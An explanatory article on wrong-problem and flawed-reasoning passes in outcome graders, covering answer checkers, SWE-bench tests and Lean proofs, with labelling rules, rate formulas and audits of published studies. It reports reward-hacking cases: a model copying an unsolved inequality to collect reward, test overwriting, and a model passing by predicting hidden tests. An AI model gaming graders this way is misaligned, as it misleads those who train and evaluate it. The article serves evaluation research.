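# When outcome graders credit right answers to the wrong problem

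## How a solution to the wrong problem passes an outcome grader

An outcome grader scores work by its end result alone, as a scanner does when it marks multiple-choice sheets. AI developers use outcome graders on a very large scale to measure what language models can do and to train them. The results they check are mostly computer programs, formal proofs and final answers to mathematics problems. Because an outcome grader doesn't check how the solver reached the result or which question the solver was working on, a solution to a different question can earn full marks if its result happens to fit.

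Giving the right answer to the wrong problem is a mistake older than AI. In 1957 the statistician Allyn Kimball proposed calling it an "error of the third kind", adding it to the two kinds his field already recognised. A human examiner who reads the whole solution will often catch it, but an outcome grader cannot, because it checks only the final answer and the evidence is in the rest of the work.

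### Answer matching, hidden tests and proof checking

Mathematics answers are usually graded with a final-answer checker, which compares the submitted answer with a stored reference answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker, first searches the model's output for something that looks like a final answer, trying the most specific formats first and preferring the last match. It converts what it finds into a common symbolic form, so that "10%" and "0.1" become the same object. It then compares that object with the reference answer as text, as an algebraic structure, and as a number within a set precision, and tests whether the difference between the two simplifies to zero. Because it extracts only the final answer, it doesn't check the working that led to it.

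A coding problem can have many correct solutions, so graders run the code instead of comparing it with a stored answer. The SWE-bench benchmark uses resolved bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must edit the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original human fix and passed after it. If they pass with the model's edit, the issue counts as solved. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the edit broke nothing else. The edit earns credit only if every test passes.

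Even proof checking, which looks like the most secure kind of outcome grading, can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Someone writes a theorem statement in a formal language such as Lean, the solver supplies a proof, and Lean's kernel (the core program that everything else relies on) confirms that the proof establishes the statement from the definitions and axioms in use. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes further checks. Listing the axioms exposes any gap that the prover filled with a placeholder. Replaying the stored proof through the kernel catches certain bugs and tricks. The strictest tool, comparator, builds the proof in a sealed environment and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in a trusted file. Even with all these checks, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. The kernel cannot detect that a statement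 means something other than what its writer intended, because it checks only whether the proof is valid.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on grading errors, note that outcome scores take little computation, need no human annotation, and have a reputation for being difficult to game. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that, in training, a programmed check removes both the subjectivity of human preference ratings and the cost of collecting them. Much of the saving comes from not having to read the solution. A fixed rule also gives the same verdict every time, so there is little to argue about.

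### Training on the grade

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the grade as a training signal. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the term. It replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a function that checks the answer. In the common version, the model makes several complete attempts (rollouts) at a task. The grader marks each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Gupta and Joshi observe that this amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including attempts it should have rejected.

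Process supervision scores the steps of a solution, with or without also scoring its final answer. The scorer can be a human or a process reward model, which is trained to score steps. Either can reject a solution whose final answer is correct.

A grader produces a false positive when it accepts wrong work and a false negative when it rejects correct work, but researchers define "wrong" differently. Gupta and Joshi point out that designers usually want the reward to track the correctness of the final answer, so a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer also wanted valid reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already used a stricter standard, counting as false positives the samples with a correct final answer but incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The looser standard is fine for compiling the answer page of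 a puzzle book, but it is a poor one for predicting how the model will do on the next problem.

### The intended, written, tested and solved questions

A graded task can involve four different questions: the intended question (what the author meant), the written question (what the text states), the tested question (what the grader checks), and the solved question (what the solver worked on). When the task is well made and the solver is careful, all four are the same. A wrong-problem pass occurs when the solved question is not the intended one and the grader accepts the work anyway. A flawed-reasoning pass occurs when the solver worked on the right question but reasoned unsoundly, and the grader accepts the work.

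The clearest case is when a solver misreads the question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) documents an example. A question about a model of a violin asked which parameter changes when a mute sits on the bridge, including whether the last member of the group (μ, a₂, f₂) goes up or down. The last member is f₂, a resonance frequency, but the AI model answered "down" based on an argument that a₂, an amplitude, decreases. "Down" was still correct because the mute adds mass, which also lowers f₂. Seeing the reference answer would not have helped someone monitoring the model catch the mistake, since the answers matched.

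Solvers also substitute an easier case for the problem they were given. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solver that assumes a triangle is equilateral in order to compute its area, on a problem where the equilateral triangle does have the largest possible area. Suppose the problem asks which triangle with perimeter 12 has the greatest area, and what that area is. A solver that assumes equal sides gets a side length of 4 and an area of 4√3, which is right, but it skips the hard part, which is showing that no other triangle has a larger area. The example is borderline because a solver that asserts without proof that the maximum must be equilateral has reasoned badly about the right question, while one that just computes the area of an equilateral triangle has answered an easier question. Both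 reach the same final number. Mang and colleagues classify the example as an unverified assumption, which is a fault of reasoning.

Sometimes the solver reads the problem correctly, but the problem is misstated. Suppose an author wants to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, in Lean, but accidentally also requires the number itself to be prime. No even number greater than 2 is prime, so the statement applies to no numbers, and a proof need only show that its conditions contradict each other. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because the statement as written is a theorem, though a vacuous one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports vacuous theorems in benchmarks used to measure AI provers, along with missing hypotheses and problems that became simpler in translation. Loose wording in ordinary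 prose can also let a solver answer the problem as written without solving the intended one, as has happened with some of Paul Erdős's open problems.

The remaining gap is between the task text and the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task text does not explicitly request. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 still passed. In its written reasoning, it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It therefore worked on the tested problem, using information that the task did not supply.

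Django's maintainers did want `edit_only`, so judged by their intention the model solved the right problem, but its pass doesn't show that it could have done so from the written request. When a model doesn't happen to remember the missing detail, the same kind of gap between the text and the tests tends to produce false negatives. In another task that OpenAI examined, the text describes one fault in a function named `nthroot_mod` while the tests cover three, and models often repair the described fault correctly and then fail. For a clear wrong-problem pass, the tests have to check something extra and overlook what was requested. For example, if the request is for a faster search and the tests check only whether a new option called `fast` exists, an option that does nothing would pass.

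### The m+n problem and the cancelled sixes

Contest authors like whole-number answers because they are easy to mark, so they often ask solvers to write the result as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submit m+n. Mang and colleagues mention a probability problem of this kind in which the correct fraction is 7/22 and a solver arrives at 9/20. Since 7+22 and 9+20 both equal 29, the wrong fraction earns the mark. They attribute the error to wrong logic and calculation, one of six patterns they use to sort flawed solutions.

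The same two fractions can also come from a misreading, as this invented problem illustrates. A shelf holds 29 books: 7 atlases, 9 novels and 13 dictionaries. The number of atlases divided by the number of all the other books is m/n in lowest terms. Find m+n.

There are 29 − 7 = 22 books that are not atlases. The ratio of atlases to other books is 7/22, which is in lowest terms, so m+n = 29. Suppose a solver misreads "atlases" as "novels" but makes no other mistake. It finds 29 − 9 = 20 books that are not novels and a ratio of 9/20, which is also in lowest terms, so m+n is again 29. The checker extracts 29, which matches the stored answer, and accepts the solution.

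The answers match because any one kind of book plus all the others makes up the whole shelf, so m+n is 29 whichever kind the solver picks, as long as the fraction does not reduce. Dictionaries, for example, give 13/16, which also sums to 29. The author thought the problem was about atlases, but the tested question is closer to "how many books are on the shelf?" A checker that compared the fractions themselves would have rejected 9/20.

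A solver asked to simplify 16/64 crosses out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator and gets 1/4, which is correct. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this example in *PRIME* to show that a grader that looks only at the outcome passes the solution, while one that also examines the derivation rejects it. This solver read the problem correctly but used a method that fails for almost all other fractions. For example, crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the true value is 1/2.

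The cancelled sixes are a flawed-reasoning pass, and the miscounted shelf is a wrong-problem pass. Mang and colleagues classify both 9/20 and 16/64 as numerical coincidence, which is reasonable for their purpose but hides a difference that matters to anyone repairing a grader. A reader who checks whether each step follows from the one before will catch the error in the cancelled sixes. The same reader could check every line of the novels solution this way and find no fault, unless they also compared its opening line with the problem.

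### Intent and reward hacking

A solution to the wrong problem can pass without any intent to deceive. Reading "novels" for "atlases" is an ordinary slip, and a prover that proves the misstated Goldbach conjecture has proved exactly the statement in the file. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. That grouping is a precaution about which checks to run, and it doesn't protect against a mistake in the trusted statement, because an honest proof of the mistaken statement also passes.

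Reward hacking means raising the score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. It partly overlaps with wrong-problem passes, and Hugging Face's documentation describes a case that is both. A problem asks the model to solve an inequality, and the reference answer is an interval. If the checker accepted any inequality equivalent to that interval, a model could copy the unsolved inequality from the question and collect the reward. The checker therefore rejects inequalities by default when the reference is an interval. A model that had learned to copy the inequality would be restating the problem instead of solving it, and this would be reward hacking whether or not the model had anything like a motive.

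Other reward hacks, such as overwriting the tests, involve no substitute question. A single misreading that happens to give 29 is better described as luck, although in RLVR it earns the same reward as a real solution. Writers differ on how broadly to use the term "reward hacking". Mang and colleagues treat right answers from unsound work as evidence of reward hacking in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a deterministic checker leaves no flawed reward model to hack, and that the only remaining failure is a solution that passes without being genuinely correct. The word "only" understates the problem, since that failure covers the examples of the violin, the triangle and the shelf of books.

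## Labelling passing solutions and computing the rate

A grader's own records don't show how many of its passes are wrong-problem passes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that the information available during RLVR is in general not enough to detect accepted errors, and their proposed correction needs extra feedback from audits. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the accepted solutions. The order of reading matters, because a solution based on a misreading of the problem, like the one about novels, can look faultless line by line.

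### Reading in the right order

The sample should consist of accepted solutions picked at random, because the aim is to find out how reliable a pass is. But labellers who know this also know that every answer matched the reference answer, which may make them lenient. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* measured this effect in AI monitors, which are models that look for errors in other models' work. The researchers gave seven monitors 82 physics solutions with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was the known correct one. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Human labellers may be less suggestible, but it takes little effort to mix in some rejected solutions, hide the verdicts, and exclude the rejected solutions from the final count.

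The reference answers need checking too. The same team reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. The audit should count solutions that match a wrong reference answer separately, because the error is in the answer key.

Before opening a solution, the labeller writes down the intended question: the quantity requested, the conditions, and the form of the answer. If the text allows two interpretations, the labeller also decides at this point whether to accept both, because someone who has already read a fluent solution may find its interpretation the natural one. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, includes a problem that asks for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The graders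 accepted either, provided that the answer stated its convention and used it consistently.

The labeller then reads the solution and writes down the question it actually answers. *RCOT* (2023), a method in which a model checks its own work, automates this step. The model rebuilds the problem from its solution and compares the result with the original, which can expose a misunderstood question or an overlooked or invented condition. A human labeller should work from the calculation and ignore any opening restatement of the problem, since a solution can copy the problem correctly and then compute something else. In the bookshelf example, the calculation answers "What is the ratio of novels to all the other books?"

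To label a solution as answering the wrong problem, the labeller should identify a specific conflict between the two written questions. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), an olympiad mathematics benchmark, uses a model to check whether a solution appears to attempt the stated problem. The model is told to quote exactly from both the problem and the solution, and to check that the final answer gives what was requested. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which analyses failed attempts by AI agents, similarly requires a label for a task-specification error to identify the requirement and the action or output that conflicts with it. Under that rule, a wrong answer or a reasoning error alone doesn't qualify. An unusual method or a terse write-up shouldn't count as answering the wrong problem either.

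The labeller judges the reasoning only at this stage. The physics team's rules are a good starting point. Under them, the labeller marks the first false step and treats an omitted derivation as incomplete, not false. A solution can try an approach and drop it without error, unless it makes a false claim along the way. These rules flag many harmless errors. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, but in 22 of those the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of thought, concerned a side claim, or was a numerical or algebraic slip that left the requested answer unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The labeller should therefore also record whether the answer depends on the error.

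### Choosing a label

The table turns these notes into a label. The labeller goes down the rows and takes the first that fits.

| Label | What the labeller must find | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal but unintended reading | The solution answers the text as written, but the author meant something else | Wrong-problem pass; repair the task |
| Misreading | A specific word, quantity or condition in the text conflicts with what the solution computes | Wrong-problem pass |
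| Easier or familiar question | The solution handles a special case or a well-known similar problem, and never argues that this settles the one set | Wrong-problem pass |
| Recall or guess | The answer appears without steps that could have produced it | Flawed-reasoning pass, reported on its own line |
| Flawed reasoning | The solution pursues the intended question, but its answer depends on a false or unjustified step | Flawed-reasoning pass |
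| Sound | The solution pursues the intended question and its argument supports the answer | Genuine pass |
| Undecided | The solution is too short to judge, or beyond the labeller's knowledge | Neither; report how many |

An annotator can test a borderline case by editing the problem. If changing one phrase would make the solution correct, the solver worked on a different question. In the bookshelf example, changing "atlases" to "novels" does this. No edit to "simplify 16/64" makes crossing out the sixes a valid method, so that solution is labelled flawed reasoning. When the test is unclear, the annotator can check whether the solution states the requirement correctly at the point where it needs it. If it does and then breaks the requirement, the label is flawed reasoning.

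The second half of that rule applies to a solution printed by Mang and colleagues. In the problem, a point goes through a three-part process six times. The problem gives the point's final position, S₆, and asks for its starting position, S₀. The model undid the parts one by one but counted each part as a whole application, so it went back only two applications and reached S₄. Applying the process twice returns any point to where it was, so S₄ equals S₀ and the answer was correct. The calculation would have been right if the problem had numbered the points after each part instead of after each full application, which suggests a misreading. But the model also wrote that S₆ is the result of applying the whole process to S₅. It stated the numbering correctly but didn't follow it, so the case counts as flawed reasoning.

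Under the editing test, the easier-question version of the equilateral triangle example is also a wrong-problem pass, because changing "the triangle with the greatest area" to "the equilateral triangle" in the problem makes the solution correct.

### When labellers disagree

Sorting errors into types is difficult. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first false one. They also assigned each error a type, but about three-quarters of these labels fell into two categories, so the team dropped the error-type field.

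*EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, had more success with a fixed order of categories. Three experts read 137 wrong answers and gave each the first of six ranked categories that applied, or "no error". Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wrong answers may be easier to classify than right ones, so the ranking may not explain all of the agreement, but it does prevent two labellers from choosing different categories when both categories apply.

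Two people should label each solution independently, and a third should settle their disagreements without knowing who proposed which label. The physics team did this with one set of labels from physicists and one from AI models. The lead author set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions overall, but for 16 of the 24 that combined a correct answer with an error. Labels are least certain for the solutions an audit is meant to find, so auditors should report the rate both with and without the settled labels. *PHYRD* applies any ruling on a disputed problem to every model, and auditors should likewise revisit every solution whose label depends on the same point.

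For now, models are better suited to picking out solutions for people to read than to producing the final count. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) planted errors in 720 correct mathematics solutions and asked three AI judges to assess them. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the untouched solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% after the researchers changed one number in the middle of each. Mang and colleagues got better results by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of error types to look for. It flagged 295 of the 304 correct-answer solutions that human annotators had found flawed, but also 93 of the 555 they had found sound. About a quarter of its flags were therefore wrong, and counting them all would have put the flawed share at 45% instead of 35%. A planted digit is subtler than many natural errors, which may explain part of the gap between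 the two studies. Neither study measured how well models spot misreadings.

### How often models misread

Published false-positive rates are seldom broken down to show how many of the passes were misreadings. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), annotators put misinterpreting the problem in the same category as misinterpreting a theorem, and misreading is not among Mang and colleagues' six types. Analyses of wrong answers are more informative because misreading is a common category in them.

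The older count comes from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced Google's Minerva models. The researchers examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved and the 8-billion-parameter version did not. They attributed 22 of the smaller model's errors (10.9%) to misunderstanding the question, 82 to incorrect reasoning and 70 to incorrect calculation. Both models are very weak by today's standards.

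A more recent count is almost identical. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 173 wrong answers by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, in *PHYSICS*, a benchmark of problems from PhD qualifying exams. In 19 of them (11.0%, from 15 problems), the model answered a different question from the one posed, for example by computing an expectation value instead of the required measurement probability. The researchers counted misread figures separately and found 35 (20.2%). Audits may differ on whether to include these, but they count as misreadings under the table above, because a solver that swaps two radii labelled in a diagram has solved a problem about a different object. Including them raises the total to 54 of 173, or 31%. That total depends heavily on a few diagrams, since two circuit problems account for 17 of the misread figures.

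Neither sample of failures was random. The Minerva sample included only problems where the two models disagreed and each had a fairly settled answer. *PHYSICS* included only clearly identifiable errors and left out responses that ran out of space. Stronger models may also have a different mix of errors. The best model in the same benchmark solved about 90% of the problems without figures, compared with 75% for Qwen3.5-9B.

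### From misreadings to a rate

Let *a* be the share of all attempts that solve the intended question soundly, and *m* the share that misread it or replace it with another. Let *c* be the collision probability, the chance that the answer to the misread question equals the reference answer. If the grader accepts every sound attempt, it accepts a share *a* of attempts for good reasons and a share *mc* through collisions. Ignoring other false passes, the wrong-problem share of passes is

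*mc* / (*a* + *mc*).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts on each of two problem sets, with the same checker and the same collision probability, *c* = 0.2. On the easy set, with *a* = 0.60 and *m* = 0.10, there are 600 sound solutions and 100 misreadings, of which 20 collide. The grader passes 620 attempts, and 20 of those, about 3%, answer the wrong question. On the hard set, with *a* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.40, there are 50 sound solutions and 400 misreadings, of which 80 collide. The grader passes 130 attempts, and 80 of those, about 62%, answer the wrong question. The share is higher because the number of misreadings per sound solution rises from 1/6 to 8. A grader that is reliable on problems a model usually solves can therefore be unreliable on problems the model mostly fails.

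If passes with flawed reasoning make up a share *f* of attempts, the wrong-problem share of passes becomes *mc* / (*a* + *mc* + *f*). With *f* = 0.05, it falls to 44% in the hard case. This drop is not an improvement, because the share of passes that are sound also falls, from 38% to 28%.

The error counts above help estimate *m*, but they cover only the misreadings that failed to collide. If *w* is the share of attempts with wrong answers and *u* is the share of wrong answers caused by misreading, then *uw* = *m*(1 − *c*), so *m* = *uw* / (1 − *c*). Qwen3.5-9B failed 208 of the 794 *PHYSICS* test problems, so *w* is about 0.26. Taking *u* = 0.11 and assuming *c* = 0.2 gives *m* ≈ 0.036. About 0.7% of attempts would then be wrong-problem passes, which is 1% of all passes. Including the misread figures raises this to about 3% of passes. These numbers are rough because they treat answers and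 problems as interchangeable and *c* is a guess. The estimate also becomes unreliable as *c* approaches 1, because a misreading that always collides never appears among the wrong answers.

### Why collisions are more common than chance

Some contests, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), require whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right one time in 1,000. If misread solutions were right only that often, *c* would be 0.001, and even the hard case above would have a wrong-problem share below 1%. But a misread solution starts from the same numbers and usually applies much of the same mathematics, so its answer is related to the correct one. In the bookshelf example, confusing one kind of book with another gives 29 every time, so *c* is 1 for that misreading.

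A model's likely guesses can also include the correct answer when it does no working. Mang and colleagues made a model give final answers without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include it 6.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that memorised answers explain much of this. The experiment shows that the answers a model gives without reasoning are far from uniform, but it can't supply a value for *c* because it didn't measure collisions after a misreading.

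The form of the answer also affects *c*. When a question asks for m+n, an absolute value, a remainder or a last digit, many different results can give the same answer. A random guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes/no question and 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. Multiple-choice questions can bring *c* back down if their wrong options include the answers that common misreadings produce. The physics team kept only questions with exact-match answers to reduce guessing, but one of its two unsupported passes was the violin question, where part of the answer was a choice between up and down.

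A loose checker raises *c* further. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer checkers on answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three rejected all of them, but the fourth allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it rejected every such answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. A solver makes this off-by-one error when it reads "at most" as "fewer than" in a counting problem. For that misreading, the fourth checker has a collision probability of 0 on answers below 10,000 and 1 on the rest.

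### Repeated attempts, small samples and denominators

More attempts give a model more chances of a wrong-problem pass. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so one such pass earns full credit, whereas it would raise the average score per attempt by only 1/64. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If a model misreads a problem the same way every time, it will get a wrong-problem pass on all 64 attempts or on none, so extra attempts don't raise the chance. Real cases lie between these extremes. The Minerva paper estimated that 30% of passes were false among problems where just one of 256 attempts had the correct answer, compared with 8% for single attempts, although neither figure separates misreadings from bad reasoning.

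Most audits cover too few solutions to give a precise rate. On Mang and colleagues' challenge set, annotators found 4 flawed passes in 29 for GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. That is 13.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 30.6% by the Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions that is reliable with small counts. The set was also deliberately hard, consisting of 32 questions on which a much smaller model's correct answers had all come from flawed solutions. The study has no category for misreading, so it is unknown how many of the four flawed passes solved the wrong problem.

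Finding no wrong-problem passes in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. If an auditor reads 100 passes and finds none, the audit rules out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 passes with none found. Several attempts at the same problem give less information than the same number of attempts at different problems, because they share the wording that can cause the misreading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, each with its three solutions, when it computes intervals.

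The choice of denominator can change a rate more than any of this. That study's two unsupported passes are 0.8% of all 237 attempts, 1.3% of the 154 accepted ones, and 8.3% of the 24 accepted ones with some error. Only one of the two, the violin solution, answered the wrong question. The other counted correctly but got the physics wrong, inferring that two energy levels coincide when they differ slightly and both fall below the stated limit. The wrong-problem share of accepted attempts is therefore 1 in 154, or 0.6%, with a Wilson interval from 0.1% to 3.6%. The interval would be somewhat different if it accounted for attempts that share a question.

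To decide how far to trust a pass, a reader needs the rate as a share of accepted attempts. The share of all attempts is useful for comparing how often two models produce such passes, but it looks reassuringly small for a model that rarely passes anything. The 10.9% and 11.0% figures are shares of wrong attempts, so they describe how a model fails and don't directly measure its passes. Undecided cases can distort any of the three rates. Xin found that one checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers it should have handled, and warns that counting crashes as rejections would make a checker look stricter than it is. Similarly, an audit that labels undecided solutions "sound" will understate the rate.

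## Auditing mathematics graders by reading the solutions

Researchers who read mathematics solutions that a final-answer checker had accepted found faults in 3% to 50% of them. Much of this range comes from differences between audits in the models, the problems and the strictness of the readers. None of the main audits reports how many solutions answered the wrong problem, but several include examples, and their categories allow rough guesses at how common such solutions could be.

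### How many accepted solutions have faults

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, report the highest rate. They collected solutions to 204 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open-weight reasoning models trained on final-answer rewards, and called the dataset MathOlympiadEval. A checker can match the final answer for 146 of the problems, and the rest ask for a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions alongside official ones, and three different people reviewed each label in turn. The models got 117 of the 146 answers right (80.1%), but the readers judged only 58 of the 146 solutions sound (39.7%). Of the 117 accepted answers, 59 had flawed reasoning (50.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 41.5% to 59.3%).

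The rate depended on where the problems came from. Readers faulted 24 of 52 accepted answers on preliminary papers for the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, 22 of 52 on problems from OpenMathReasoning (a public training dataset), and all 13 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Guo and colleagues warn that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning contain flaws, but in their results table 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning (30 of 52). They seem to have inverted the figure, in which case the flawed share is 42.3%.

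Mang and colleagues found a lower rate with a much weaker model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on final-answer rewards and had it attempt 170 problems from four benchmarks, four times each. Four PhD students read the solutions, using search engines and AI models for help, and discarded any they couldn't judge. The students faulted 152 of the 403 accepted solutions, or 37.7%.

Wang and colleagues used a more lenient standard in their 2025 audit. Their annotators could overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer, and they accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistakes. On 90 AIME problems, with a reward model choosing the best of 256 attempts, the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 25 answers right, and 4 of those solutions (16.0%) were flawed. A related model trained on final-answer rewards had 7 flawed solutions in 27 (25.9%), but with so few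 solutions the difference could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model that reasons at length before writing up its answer, had only 2 in 69 (2.9%, with an interval of 0.8% to 10.0%). Its true rate may be higher, because the annotators marked only the write-ups, and many left out so much that they were hard to check.

| Audit | Model | Problems | Flawed share of accepted solutions |
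|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Olympiad-style problems | 59 of 117 (50%) |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on final answers | Four mathematics benchmarks | 152 of 403 (38%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME 2022–2024 | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2022–2024 | 2 of 69 (3%) |

An average of these rates wouldn't describe any model or set of problems. The readers also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. A solution could fail under the first team's rule, which requires every step to follow from the ones before, but pass under the last team's.

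The table omits one figure that seems to belong in it. Wang and colleagues, a different team, report in *PRIME* that 16.98% of responses to college-level science and mathematics questions had a correct outcome but a flawed derivation. Each of their 18 annotators had to pass a screening test, and an inspector checked 50 labels in every batch of 300 and sent the batch back if more than 10% had problems.

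The 16.98% seems to be a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers, so the share among accepted answers would be higher. The team tested several AI graders on these "lucky guesses", and every accuracy they report works out to a whole number of cases out of 429, which is about 17% of the benchmark's 2,530 responses. The benchmark also kept only responses on which an AI grader gave conflicting verdicts in eight tries. This left out the easy cases, so the share could be much lower among ordinary responses. The figure also mixes mathematics with physics, chemistry and biology.

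### Harder problems and more attempts

Comparisons within one audit are more reliable, because the same readers applied the same rule throughout. Both audits that compared benchmarks found more flawed passes on harder problems. Mang and colleagues also labelled solutions from a second version of their model, which was trained on scores for its reasoning. Across both versions, readers faulted 44 of 316 accepted solutions (14%) on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and 124 of 236 (53%) on OlympiadBench. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, from MATH to AIME to the harder Omni-MATH. The rate formula above predicts part of this increase.

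Larger models weren't always more reliable. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher flawed share than the much smaller, specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's tendency to skip steps and make logical errors.

Taking more attempts raised accuracy without removing the flaws. At every number of attempts they tried, up to 256, the accuracy the checker reported stayed above the accuracy human readers confirmed. The gap was widest for pass@N, which overstates the score a perfect selection method could achieve because some of the problems it counts as solved have no sound solution to select. Mang and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024. Their model trained on final answers had a pass@N of 57.9%, but only 26.7% when an AI judge also had to approve the reasoning. The judge wrongly rejects some sound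 solutions, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 26.7%.

### Six patterns in flawed solutions

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions from that model into six categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and the human readers then applied and revised them.

| Pattern | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 |
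| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Checking *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every *n* |
| "Miracle steps" | 21 | Solving an equation to get −827, then writing the correct 73 on the next line |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

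The counts add up to 131, fewer than the 152 flawed passes above, so they are better evidence of the proportions than of the total.

The miracle steps suggest that the model sometimes has the answer before working it out. The researchers tested this with the experiment described earlier, in which the model gave final answers with no working. On problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw. They argue that memorisation is the cause and that the problems weren't simply easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of competition problems in a single attempt even with full working. They describe the link as a correlation. With only 21 miracle steps, the 20-point gap is imprecise, and the 63% rate for other flaws is already high.

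A model that remembers the answer can end with it however the solution has gone wrong, even if the solution has switched to a different problem. Guo and colleagues print a geometry solution that seems to show this. The problem gives some lengths in a triangle *ABC* and asks for the value of an expression involving the bisector of angle *A*. The model places the corner *C* on the bisector, which is impossible in a triangle. It then gets 5(*x* − 3)/(*x* − 5), where *x* is a side length greater than 5, and states that this equals 3. No such *x* makes that true, but 3 is the correct answer. The annotators recorded a calculation error. "Recall or guess" would be a better label, since nothing in the working could have produced the 3.

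To see whether stronger models also had these flaws, Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 the 32-question challenge set described earlier. Each model answered each question once, and human annotators read the results. Among correct answers, the flawed solutions numbered:

- 4 of 29 for GPT-5-thinking (13.8%)
- 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.6%)
- 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42.3%)
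- 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48.0%)

These rates don't carry over to ordinary problems. Every question in the set has a known unsound route to the right answer, and the set excludes any question that Qwen3-4B solved soundly even once in 32 attempts. The samples are also small, so o4-mini's interval runs from 30% to 67%. The annotators noted that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, so some of its apparent flaws may be steps it took but didn't show.

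### Models released in 2026

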